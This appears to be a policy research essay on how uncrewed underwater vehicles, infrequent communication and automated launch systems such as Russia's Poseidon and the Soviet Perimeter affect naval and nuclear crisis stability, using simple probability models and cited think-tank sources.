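The model spreads changes evenly over time, but real ones come in clusters. Suppose a 90-day mission sees the same nine changes, but eight of them fall within a ten-day crisis. With contact every three days, the chance of a change before the next contact is about 4 percent in the quiet weeks and 91 percent during the crisis, compared with 26 percent throughout if the changes are spread evenly. Clustering cuts the number of intervals in which something changes from about eight to four over the mission, but three of those four fall in the crisis, when a mistake would do the most damage.

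The model also leaves out what the vehicle can do while following an outdated order. Suppose that the commander withdraws permission to attack, at a random moment, and that every 20 days on average the vehicle meets a ship it would attack under its old orders. The chance that it meets one before it hears of the withdrawal is about 7 percent with contact every 3 days, and 28 percent with contact every 14. An unarmed vehicle has the same chance of following a ship it should have left alone, but its government can apologise and bring the vehicle home. A torpedo hit can't be undone.

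The best reply to the argument is that λ depends on the orders as well as on events. An order to stay inside a 20-mile box, record passing ships and hold fire will remain valid after almost any political change, but an order to sink any submarine that leaves a certain bay becomes wrong as soon as either government changes its mind. A commander can therefore keep orders valid for longer by narrowing them, though a vehicle with very narrow orders may not be worth sending.

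### A ceasefire that arrives late

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a think-tank paper by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, applies the problem to ending a war. Leaders can stop the fighting only if their forces receive the order, and a vehicle without a communications link won't receive it. Fighting could then continue after both sides want it to end. The talks could also fail earlier, because a government that can't promise to stop all its weapons has less to offer.

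CNAS itself replies that crewed forces have always had this problem. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news travelled across the Atlantic by ship. The war was not legally over, since the United States had not yet ratified the treaty, but soldiers died in a dispute that diplomats had already settled. The treaty allowed for slow news at sea by letting each side keep ships it captured up to 12 days after ratification off most of the North American coast, and up to 120 days after it in the most distant waters.

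Governments could do something similar now by giving underwater vehicles a later deadline than other forces. If the longest contact interval is 72 hours, the deadline could be 72 hours after the ceasefire, or 144 hours to allow for one missed contact. The extra time matters for a fleet because, if each of ten vehicles has a 95 percent chance of receiving the order at its first contact, the chance that all ten receive it is only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). After two contacts it is about 98 percent. Both figures assume that failures are independent, but enemy jamming or a broken shore transmitter would affect all ten vehicles together.

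To arrange such a deadline, a government has to admit that it has armed vehicles in the area and say roughly how long they stay silent. It may be willing to do this at the end of a war, but is less likely to in a crisis short of war, when it still wants the vehicles hidden.

Infrequent contact is harder to work around for small signals of restraint than for ceasefires. A president who wants to calm a crisis might pull ships back for a day and watch whether the other side does the same. If the ships pull back on Tuesday, a vehicle that won't make contact until Thursday can't be ordered to join them. If the other side detects the vehicle still trailing a submarine that afternoon, it may reasonably conclude that the ships' withdrawal was a trick.

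### A fault or a decision

If a vehicle attacks, the victim's government has to work out what the attack meant. CNAS asks whether that government should treat a shot from an autonomous system as a signal from the other side's leaders or as an accident. Panter, a former US Navy officer who studies naval crises, describes a paradox in which the more autonomously a vessel operates, the easier it is to trace its behaviour to its programming, but the harder it is to tell whether any person intended what it did on that occasion. On this argument, a government that cannot tell may assume the worst and hit back.

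How far it should assume the worst depends on what it believes about faults. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that it had put the chance that its rival had decided to attack at 5 percent. If the rival had so decided, an incident like this one would be 50 percent likely. If not, a fault or an old order would cause one 1 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was deliberate is now

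0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.72

If faults and old orders cause such incidents 5 percent of the time, the probability that the incident was deliberate falls to 34 percent. An owner known for reliable vehicles will therefore find it harder to convince anyone that an accident was an accident. An owner known for faulty ones gets more benefit of the doubt, even when it acted deliberately.

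The owner may not know the truth either. A drone aircraft returns within hours and engineers can examine it, as Panter points out, but an underwater vehicle may be weeks from port. UNIDIR asks how anyone would know, without communications, whether such a vehicle was working as designed or somebody had interfered with it. Until the vehicle next made contact, a minister might only be able to tell a rival government that the matter was being investigated, which might not reassure the rival because a guilty government would say the same thing.

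On the other hand, doubt about whether an act was intended can help leaders who want to avoid a war. A government that accepts a malfunction as the explanation can demand compensation instead of retaliating, and can justify that choice to its own public. CNAS also notes that states have never been sure whether a rival's crewed forces were acting on instructions. This argument is fairly convincing for a collision or a trespass, but much weaker if the vehicle has sunk a submarine with a hundred people aboard, because few governments could then risk appearing to believe a convenient story.

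### Authorising force before the link fails

The arguments so far concern orders that were right when given. A commander who expects to lose contact may also have a reason to give an order that is wrong from the start. Jamming and attacks on shore transmitters are likely to begin in the first hours of a war, and a vehicle without permission to fire by then may never get it. At the last reliable contact, the commander must either authorise force while war is only a possibility or accept that the vehicle may contribute nothing if war comes.

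Authorising force before contact is lost is a bet on whether war will break out before the next contact. Let p be the probability that it does, B the value of having the vehicle attack in that case, and C the harm done by an attack if there is no war. Authorising force makes sense when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when p is above C/(B + C). That threshold is 90 percent for a commander who thinks a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, and 20 percent for one who thinks a missed opportunity is four times as bad as a mistaken attack. With a working link, the commander could avoid the bet by waiting to see whether war came.

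In *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, Panter and Falcone (2022) find a similar pressure in surface fleets. The US Navy plans to put many of its sensors on uncrewed ships and keep most of its missiles on crewed ones. The computers that monitor an uncrewed ship's engines and cooling also depend on both, so a small fault can spread, with no sailor there to hear an odd noise or push a loose cable back in. Panter and Falcone expect the sensor ships to fail first, which would leave commanders with plenty of missiles but less and less information about where to aim them. Some would want to fire while they could still locate targets. The argument rests on engineering and on the Navy's plans, since no such fleet has yet been through a crisis.

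Nuclear strategists have long studied early authorisation. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states endanger stability when, early in a crisis, they enable lower-level commanders to use nuclear weapons, because this makes the weapons more likely to be used even if neither side crosses a recognised red line. In an armed UUV, software takes the place of the lower-level commander. It would hold the authority just as early and would likewise be unable to consult anyone.

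Horowitz gives the most persuasive reason to doubt that commanders would give in to this pressure. Leaders generally want to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, and armed forces like to keep full control of their weapons. He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, and the wish to keep control is surely weaker for a torpedo. But a navy also loses much less if one torpedo-carrying vehicle takes no part in the first week of a war, so B should be small for most conventional missions. It would be larger for a navy that depended on these vehicles and had few crewed submarines to use instead.

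### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying difficulty the always/never problem. As Narang (2020) summarises it, states need their nuclear weapons always to be usable when they want them and never to be used otherwise. Strategists call measures that serve the first aim positive control and those that serve the second negative control. A state that leans towards "always" tends to give commanders in the field the ability to fire (delegative control), while one that leans towards "never" keeps that ability at the centre (assertive control).

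An armed vehicle that makes contact every 14 days faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If its permission to attack lasts until the next contact, there is a 28 percent chance, as calculated above, that it will meet a target after the commander has withdrawn permission but before the vehicle receives the order. If permission instead lapses one day after each contact, that chance drops to about 0.2 percent. But the vehicle could then use its weapons on only one day in 14, so it would let about 93 percent of legitimate targets pass.

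Better software doesn't remove this trade-off, because the missing information is ashore. A vehicle could identify every ship perfectly and still lack confirmation that it was allowed to sink them. More frequent contact helps with both aims, since permission could then be short-lived but renewed often enough to be nearly always in force. However, it also makes a vehicle that must stay hidden easier to detect.

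### Silence as value and danger

UNIDIR pointed out in 2015 that vehicles which rarely communicate are harder to find and give an enemy fewer chances to jam them or take them over. But their owner also has fewer chances to change their orders, check that they are working or even find out where they are. UNIDIR concluded that the ability to operate with little contact is both the most useful and the most worrying property of these vehicles.

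Extending the earlier model shows why the paradox is hard to escape. Let each trip to the surface carry a chance p of discovery, at a cost D, and let h be the cost of each day on outdated orders. Coming up every T days costs pD/T a day on average. For short intervals, the vehicle spends about λT/2 of its time on outdated orders, which costs hλT/2 a day. The total is lowest when

T = √(2pD/(hλ))

If p is 1 percent, λ is one change per ten days, and discovery is as bad as 45 days on outdated orders, the best interval is about 3 days. In the ten-day crisis described above, λ rises to 0.8 a day. The approximation λT/2 is too rough at that rate, but the exact formula gives a best interval of about a day and a half. However, the other side will also be hunting harder, and losing the vehicle will matter more. If that makes pD eight times as large, each trip up does as much harm, on average, as 3.6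 days on outdated orders. Fresh orders stay current for only 1.25 days on average, so the vehicle would do best not to come up at all until the crisis eased. If a day on outdated orders also does eight times as much harm, the best interval returns to a day and a half. A crisis strengthens the reasons both to communicate and to stay silent, so even with the best possible interval, a navy is much worse off than it was in peacetime.

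In the model, both kinds of loss fall only on the owner. But outdated orders also endanger the other side and passing ships, and the owner has little reason to give those dangers full weight. Navies left to themselves will therefore tend to choose longer intervals between contacts than would be best for everyone.

### Giving up recall on purpose

Some governments might see an advantage in a vehicle they can't call back. Panter raises this possibility, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's account of bargaining, in which a state can make a threat believable by removing its own ability to back down. For example, a state could try to run a blockade with vessels that nobody can recall. The blockading navy would know that a clash could be avoided only if it let them through.

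This works only if the other side knows the vessels are there and believes they can't be recalled. A surface ship is visible, but a hidden submarine can't serve as a threat until its owner announces it, and the announcement helps the other side look for it. Even with a surface ship, Panter notes, a state could claim that the vessel was beyond recall while keeping a secret way to stop it. A rival that suspected such a bluff might refuse to back down when the vessel really couldn't be stopped.

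Both sides can also use this tactic. If each sends vehicles that can't turn back, each is relying on the other to prevent the collision, and neither can. Horowitz's point that leaders dislike limiting their own options suggests that they would rarely try this deliberately. They could more easily end up in the same position by accident, after sending the vehicles weeks earlier for some other reason.

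### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Those who argue that these vehicles calm crises usually start from the fact that they carry no crew. They reason that people demand revenge for deaths, and nobody dies when a state destroys an uncrewed vehicle, so the vehicle's owner is under less pressure to retaliate. Panter gives three air incidents that seem to fit. Iran shot down an American RQ-4 drone in 2019, and in March 2023 Russian fighters damaged an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and forced it to crash. The United States did not respond to either with force. By contrast, after Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British surveillance plane in late 2022, senior defence officials indicated that the consequences could have been severe.

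The argument applies only to attacks on the vehicle, not to attacks by it. A torpedo fired from an uncrewed craft kills as many sailors as one fired from a crewed craft. If an armed vehicle carried out an order its government had withdrawn, the deaths would be on the other side, and the demands for revenge would come from there.

Panter's own objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. A navy that expects its vehicles to cause less trouble may send them closer to a rival's coast, where the rival might mistake them for the start of an attack. If removing the crew halves the chance that an encounter escalates, but the navy sends vehicles into three times as many encounters, the expected number of escalations rises by half. Altmann and Sauer argue that sparing soldiers, though good in itself, also makes it politically easier to use force, especially in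 democracies.

Specialists disagree about which effect is larger. According to The Forge, an Australian military education site, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that states retaliate less fiercely for lost drones, while a report by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, considers automated systems likely to escalate conflicts. The Forge adds that the CNA report is mostly conceptual and lacks real cases. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a summary of work on the maritime domain, warns against treating uncrewed systems as equivalent to crewed ones. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* concludes that even the effect of large drone aircraft on escalation is not well or consistently understood.

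The evidence from aircraft also transfers poorly to submarines. Panter expects most uncrewed vessels to work in groups with crewed ships, so losing one could weaken a whole fleet. Its owner might then care less about the price of the hull than about whether the loss was the start of a war. He acknowledges that all of this, including his own argument, is projection, because so few navies have used such vessels.

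### A hidden force and the pressure to hurry

Horowitz argues that nuclear states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. By analogy, a navy with armed vehicles safely hidden at sea could still fight after a surprise attack on its ports, so its leaders could take an extra day to find out what had happened. This may be the best argument in favour of the vehicles, because it makes their lack of contact a reason for leaders to be patient.

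The argument that hidden vehicles reduce the pressure to authorise force early also assumes that their owner can still reach them after an attack. A hidden vehicle that never receives the order to fight is as useless as a sunk one. If the owner doubts that the order will get through, it is again under pressure to authorise force early. The rival is also tempted to strike early, because destroying a few shore transmitters in the first hour might neutralise vehicles that it could never find.

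Conventional vehicles can't wait very long either. An Orca-like vehicle with 90 days of energy that sailed from Guam to Avacha Bay could spend about 22 days on station, so keeping one there at all times would take more than four vehicles, even with no time in port between trips. A navy with only one or two might feel it had to act before a vehicle's energy ran low, even though hiding the vehicles was supposed to prevent such haste.

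Crisis stability also depends on how calm the other side stays. Observers can count tanks and watch satellite launches, but they see very little of what happens under water, and UNIDIR warns that this could destabilise relations when they are already tense. A government that suspects armed vehicles are outside its harbours can't check how many there are or what their orders are. It may send its fleet to sea early to keep it from being trapped, and its rival may take that as preparation for war.

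### Obeying orders exactly

Supporters of autonomous weapons can point to B-59, whose frightened captain was apparently ready to go beyond his instructions. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, report the supporters' argument that machines feel neither fear nor stress and have no instinct for self-preservation, so they could hold their fire even under attack. By this reasoning, fewer escalations should begin with a panicking officer if commanders write careful orders and vehicles carry them out exactly.

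CNAS argues that commanders often give inexact orders and rely on people to interpret them. A government might tell its forces to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and leave officers to work out what that means when a foreign ship crosses a line at night. An autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. Sending such a system into a crisis therefore commits its owner to responses chosen in advance, even though no commander can foresee every encounter.

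CNAS also wrote in 2021 that the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance. That judgement is out of date, because current language models can explain such guidance and discuss hard cases. It is less clear whether one could apply it reliably to a faint sonar contact with nobody to consult. Horowitz expects armed forces to trust new technologies too much at first, when hype exceeds performance, and then too little. In the first phase, a navy might give orders too vague for the vehicle to handle.

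Armed vehicles can end up in a confrontation even when they follow sensible orders exactly. Suppose one country's vehicle has orders to stay within two kilometres of any foreign vehicle it finds, and another's has orders to treat anything that follows it for an hour as hostile. If the first finds the second and follows it for an hour, the second will treat it as hostile, although both have obeyed their orders. According to a 2023 article from NDU Press, the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, accidental or inadvertent escalation becomes more likely without a clear way to assess how different countries' autonomous weapons will interact.

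Altmann and Sauer worry most about such interactions at high speed. Their main example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive down American share prices until the market's emergency safeguards took effect. Submarines travelling at 3 knots won't interact that fast, so another of their examples fits better. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs followed their owners' instructions and kept reacting to each other for weeks while nobody was watching. The price of a biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

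### Vehicles that wait

An unarmed vehicle avoids most of these problems. It can't sink anything by mistake, so it can stay in place through a crisis while its owner decides what to do. It may also reduce tension by showing a government that the fleet it feared is still in port. Panter mentions a suggestion by the scholars Caverley and Dombrowski that would strengthen the case for unarmed vehicles. Warships usually carry both sensors and weapons, which makes it hard to tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If navies put the two on separate vessels, each side might find it easier to judge the other's intentions.

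But the rival has to know which vessels are unarmed. García García and colleagues found that researchers working from public records often can't tell, and a sonar operator with one faint contact will know even less. Sensors can also be provocative even if they are unarmed. Panter notes that a navy may spread them widely because they seem harmless, including where they could find a rival's missile submarines. If war looks likely, they are also an attractive first target for an enemy that wants to blind the fleet.

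Whether a vehicle waits for orders depends on its weapons and also on what it does by default when its link fails. Defense One's *Will Subdrones Cause World War III?* describes a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to place pods on the ocean floor, possibly for years, until somebody commands them to release a drone or some other weapon. A pod that loses its link releases nothing, while a roaming vehicle with standing permission to attack can still do so.

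A "go code" like the one in DASA's sample mission would keep armed vehicles, like the pod, from acting until they receive a signal. That would answer most of the arguments about outdated orders and late ceasefires, but an enemy could then disarm the vehicles by blocking the code. Navies with the least reliable links would have the most to lose from this default and would be the most tempted to let their vehicles act without a signal, even though their vehicles are also the most likely to miss a recall.

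## Nuclear weapons: uncrewed carriers, hunted submarines and automatic launch

Nuclear states have a stronger reason than ordinary navies to let weapons act without a signal, and much more to fear if one acts by mistake. A navy loses the use of a few torpedoes if its armed vehicle never receives a code to fire, but a state whose nuclear forces never receive a launch order may lose its ability to retaliate. Fear of that retaliation is what deters a nuclear attack.

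A state could put nuclear weapons on vehicles with no crew, send autonomous vehicles to hunt a rival's missile submarines, or automate the order to launch. It could do any of these without the others, and the evidence on each is different. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) examines all three, but its judgements about software are more out of date than those about distance, sonar and strategy.

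### Nuclear patrols without a crew

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish between launch platforms and delivery vehicles. A launch platform, such as a submarine or a bomber, takes a weapon within reach of its target and then returns. A delivery vehicle, such as a missile or a torpedo, carries the warhead the rest of the way and doesn't return. Launch platforms have historically had crews, but delivery vehicles have long worked without them. A ballistic missile, for example, steers itself to its assigned target after launch.

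Leaders normally launch a missile after they have decided to attack, but they send a platform on patrol in peacetime, when they hope never to use its weapons. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if the platform has no crew, leaders have in effect delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to some combination of its communications links and onboard automation. Nobody would be aboard to question a strange order, disconnect a faulty computer or guard the warheads.

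Designers face the always/never problem again when they decide where to keep the code that unlocks the weapons. If commanders ashore keep it, an enemy can disarm the vehicle by destroying the transmitters. If the vehicle carries it, a software fault or an intruder could fire the weapons without a crew having to agree.

Encrypted links help the owner keep control of the vehicle, as does a rule that sends it home when contact fails. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that such measures can guarantee control, citing the American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011. They also worry about hacking, because an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to cut power to a system that an intruder has taken over. Removing the communications links would block some attacks, but then nobody could recall the vehicle. In the worst case, which they consider less likely, a third country could take over the vehicle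 and use it to start a war between two others.

States might still want uncrewed nuclear platforms because they can stay out longer. According to Horowitz and colleagues, B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. With uncrewed bombers, a state that feared a surprise attack on its airfields could keep more of its fleet in the air. Endurance is a weaker reason to want uncrewed submarines, since crewed nuclear submarines already patrol for months. A ruler who feared his own officers might also like weapons that only a few trusted people controlled.

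American officers have shown little enthusiasm for uncrewed nuclear bombers. In a 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force doubted that nuclear strike would be feasible without new safeguards and said it might not consider it even with them. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber. By contrast, a Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. These are the views of some officers from a decade or more ago, and they don't bind either government.

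### What is known about Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead. Because it travels under water, it doesn't have to get past missile defences. Russian television showed a briefing page about it in 2015, and President Putin announced it in March 2018. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that he justified it as a response to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them.

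Most public information about Poseidon comes from Russian officials, Russian media or outside estimates. TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) describes firm details as "almost non-existent". The table also draws on Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) and ClickOrlando's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully* (2025).

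| Property | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 or 24 m | Russian media in TWZ; Nilsen gives the higher figure |
| Weight | 110 tons | Russian media |
| Range | About 10,000 km | Outside analysts |
| Maximum depth | 1,000 m | Reports that Nilsen repeats without endorsing |
| Top speed | 70 to 100 knots | Horowitz and colleagues use 70; TWZ suspects that 100 is an exaggeration |
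| Reactor | A hundredth of the size of a submarine's | Putin, in ClickOrlando |
| Warhead | 2 megatons | A suggestion by arms control experts |

The tests are similarly hard to check. In January 2023 Russian state media reported that the submarine *Belgorod* had ejected mock-ups of the weapon, probably without a running reactor. On 29 October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon the day before and that its reactor had started and run for an unspecified time. TWZ found no independent verification and few of the ship and aircraft movements it would expect, although one analyst counted six unidentified ships that day near Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where Russia has often tested weapons. Even if Putin's account is accurate, it shows only that the reactor worked at sea, not that Poseidon can cross an ocean or find a harbour.

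Poseidon was apparently still unfinished ten months later. *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море* (Belkin, 2026), an article for a Russian state outlet, refers to Putin's remarks that work on it would soon be complete. *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine that Russia designed from the start to carry Poseidon, left harbour for trials on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites. Russia began building it in 2014 and planned to have it in service by 2020. *Khabarovsk* and *Belgorod* can reportedly carry six Poseidons each. Russia has started work on a second submarine of the *Khabarovsk* class and plans a third.

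*Khabarovsk* has a crew, and Poseidon is a delivery vehicle by the definitions above because it is not meant to return. However, a nuclear-powered vehicle might cruise for a very long time before attacking, and Horowitz and colleagues note that launching a delivery vehicle need not mean an attack is imminent if it can loiter while it waits for authorisation. A Poseidon that waited off a coast for a final code would in effect be an uncrewed nuclear patrol, though there is no public evidence that Russia plans to use it this way.

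### Two days in which the war could end

A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, whereas Poseidon would take days. Horowitz and colleagues calculate its travel time to New York at 70 knots, and the last column of the table gives times for the same journeys at an assumed 30 knots.

| Starting point | Distance (nautical miles) | Time at 70 knots | Time at 30 knots |
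|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 11 hours | 25 hours |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 hours | 4 days |
| Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 hours | 5.6 days |

Russia might run Poseidon at the slower speed to avoid detection, because a fast vehicle makes more noise. Putin has said Poseidon relies on quietness as well as speed and depth, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputes that it would be particularly quiet. A slower journey would leave even more time for the political situation to change.

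A nuclear war that had begun with a few strikes might stop within those hours if leaders on both sides wanted to end it. If Russia couldn't recall the Poseidon, its negotiators would be offering a ceasefire while the weapon was still on its way to an American city. They could admit this and help the Americans look for it, or say nothing, in which case the ceasefire would collapse when the weapon arrived.

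Recalling the vehicle would be hard at the depths Russia is said to want it to reach. Even at 76 hertz, the frequency of the old American submarine transmitters, a radio signal loses about 300 decibels by the time it reaches 1,000 metres. The vehicle would have to come up to listen. If it did so every 12 hours, it would travel 840 nautical miles between contacts at 70 knots. If the recall were sent by sound, the vehicle would probably have to detect it over its own noise. Horowitz and colleagues add that a recall function could fail like any other, and that hackers could attack it.

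William Alberque, a former NATO official, sees a use for such a slow weapon. Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν για να τρομοκρατήσει* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph, quotes him as saying that Russia could launch Poseidons early in a crisis and threaten to hit American submarine bases if the United States intervened. The threat makes sense only if Russia can call off the attack, because otherwise the United States gains nothing by staying out. A Poseidon that needed a final code before attacking would solve this problem, but Russia would then have to keep a radio link open to a nuclear weapon off the coast of an alarmed adversary.

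### A small addition to a large arsenal

Horowitz and colleagues expect Poseidon to have only a marginal effect on the nuclear balance. It can destroy ports and coastal cities but can't reach command centres or missile silos inland, so Russian planners would still worry about whether their missiles could get through American defences. If its warhead is as large as Putin has suggested, it is also a poor weapon for a limited strike, because a state that uses one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping does not want to destroy a whole coastline.

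The size of Russia's arsenal supports their view. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, about 704 of them on submarine missiles. According to Newsit, Russia planned to acquire 30 Poseidons. If each carried one warhead, they would add less than 2 percent to the number deployed. One or two Poseidons could still kill millions of people, and the weapons would matter more if American defences became able to stop most Russian missiles.

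Poseidon's effect at sea is less clear. Russia might be more willing to use a nuclear weapon against an aircraft carrier group than against a city, and a weapon suited to such a strike could make it more likely. Horowitz and colleagues think the prospect of such a strike might restrain Western governments or lead them to promise a nuclear response. A weapon like Poseidon could also matter more between other rivals if one of them had most of its important targets near the coast.

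It is unclear whether Poseidon uses AI. A Russian article from 2016 suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the Russian government has said little about this. Sutton expects its route to be simple and fairly direct, because simple systems are more reliable. His reasoning is persuasive for a weapon that has to work once, after days alone at sea. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target. Even with only an autopilot, it could create the problem of the two-day journey.

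### Looking for missile submarines

Missile submarines survive by hiding, so a cheap way to find them would weaken the main guarantee of retaliation. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that new sensors on uncrewed vehicles are leaving submarines "increasingly vulnerable to detection". The vehicles it describes use active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. A crewed submarine rarely uses it because the pulse gives away its position, but a navy may accept that risk for a machine. CSIS's example is SHARK, a DARPA-sponsored vehicle for detecting and following quiet submarines. It also lists ACTUV, an uncrewed surface vessel, among newer technologies for detecting submarines.

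The number of vehicles a navy would need depends mainly on how far each one can detect a submarine. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in a million square kilometres of sea, an area about the size of Egypt. Each vehicle covers a circle, so doubling its detection range quadruples the area it covers. The third column assumes that each vehicle spends about 22 days of a 90-day mission on station, as an Orca-sized vehicle sailing from Guam to Avacha Bay would.

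| Detection range | Vehicles on station | Vehicles needed in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 12,700 | 52,000 |
| 10 km | 3,200 | 13,000 |
| 50 km | 130 | 520 |
| 100 km | 32 | 130 |

Circles placed side by side leave gaps, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. CSIS disagrees with Horowitz and colleagues largely over which row is realistic. CSIS expects advanced systems to detect submarines at tens to thousands of kilometres, depending on conditions, but it acknowledges that little public information exists, and its example source dates from 1995. Horowitz and colleagues answer that a cheap vehicle has little room for sensors or power, so its detection range will be limited whatever kind of sensor it uses. They have the better argument about small vehicles. A large vehicle might detect submarines from much farther away, but few navies could afford hundreds of them.

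Once a tracker finds a submarine, the tracker has to keep up with it. At 8 knots, the Orca-like vehicle can travel only about 2,500 nautical miles, which takes 13 days. If the submarine speeds up to 20 knots, it pulls away by 12 nautical miles an hour and leaves a 10-kilometre detection circle in under half an hour. It makes more noise at that speed, so another tracker may detect it, but the two trackers then have to exchange data underwater, where little can be sent over any distance. Gliders last much longer than battery vehicles but are too slow to follow a submarine. A surface vessel like ACTUV can report by radio, but the submarine's defenders can see it and jam or sink it.

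If the tracker is unarmed, a ship or aircraft also has to bring a weapon to attack the submarine. An armed ship 200 nautical miles away would take eight hours to arrive at 25 knots. If the tracker lost contact as the ship set out, a submarine moving at only 5 knots could be anywhere within about 5,000 square nautical miles by the time the ship arrived. An aircraft would get there sooner. A navy could shorten the delay further by arming the trackers, but then armed vehicles would be following a rival's nuclear forces while out of contact with anyone who could restrain them.

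A disarming attack would have to destroy every submarine at sea at nearly the same time. Suppose four are on patrol and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, which is far better than anything now plausible. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists eight submarines with 128 Bulava missiles between them, each with six warheads. A single survivor of that type could carry 96 warheads, which is more than enough to deter most leaders from trying such an attack.

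Submarines are easier to find in narrow waters because the hunter knows where they must pass. According to Horowitz and colleagues, only Chinese and British missile submarines have to go through such places to reach their main targets. China can also reach those targets with mobile missiles on land, but all of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, and normally only one submarine is on patrol. The difficulty of destroying several submarines at once therefore does little to protect Britain, which depends on that one being hard to follow. Horowitz and colleagues cite a British admiral's view that watching the waters north and south of Ireland would still take many sensors, which British forces could jam, deceive or destroy.

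Since 2019, better machine learning has probably made it easier to pick out a submarine in a noisy recording. It does less to improve batteries and communications, which Furgolle still listed in 2026 as particular limits on underwater drones. For now, autonomous trackers look more useful for adding to existing searches than for finding an entire fleet.

### Why fear of being found matters

Trackers that don't work could still make a crisis worse. Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who believe their submarines are vulnerable, correctly or not, may put their forces on higher alert or give local commanders authority to launch. A navy that has never caught anything following its submarines can't be sure whether there were no trackers or they were too quiet to hear. Its rival can't easily reassure it, since explaining why the trackers would fail means revealing how they work.

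The rival may also trail a missile submarine by mistake, as the admiral did in the example of inadvertent escalation. If its vehicle used active sonar, the submarine's crew would hear the pulses and report that somebody was hunting them. Russia's official nuclear policy makes such an encounter more dangerous. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the conditions it set out in 2024 for possible nuclear use include an attack on critical infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. An attack on a missile submarine would arguably qualify, and the captain might find it hard to tell whether a vehicle was only tracking the submarine or about to attack it.

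### Perimeter

The Soviet Union appears to have built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues describe it mainly from interviews that former Soviet officials gave in the early 1990s. Leaders were to switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected an explosion, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, it would transfer authority to launch to duty officers in an underground bunker. Accounts of the set time range from about 15 minutes to an hour. The officers would fire rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

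Perimeter in effect followed a lost-communications rule under which silence allowed an attack. It had to work this way because the attack it was meant to answer would have killed the people who sent its messages. An underwater vehicle with a cautious rule does the opposite and goes home when an expected message fails to arrive.

People interviewed about the system disagreed about how automatic it was. Some former officials said the Soviet Union had studied and perhaps developed a "dead hand" but never put it into service, though they may have meant a version that needed no people. Others said the system was active but were vague about how automatic it was. The account with officers in a bunker is the best supported, but it still relies on memory, and people who worked on a secret system may have known only their own part of it.

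Requiring both an explosion and silence protected against a faulty radio or a single bad sensor, but less so against one event that caused both, such as an accidental nuclear explosion near military headquarters. The officers in the bunker might have noticed that something was wrong, but they would have had little information beyond the machine's output.

Stanislav Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when the Soviet satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at about even and reported a malfunction. He had superiors to report to, which put him in a better position than Perimeter's officers, who would take over only when they could reach nobody above them.

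Even so, former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to make an early launch less likely. A leader who gets an uncertain warning and expects to be dead in 20 minutes feels pressure to launch while he can. If he trusts that retaliation will happen without him, he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Under the formula for authorising force early, for example, a leader who thinks failing to launch in time is four times as bad as launching on a false alarm will launch once the chance that the warning is real passes 20 percent. If he thinks the two mistakes are equally bad because Perimeter would save most of the retaliation, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

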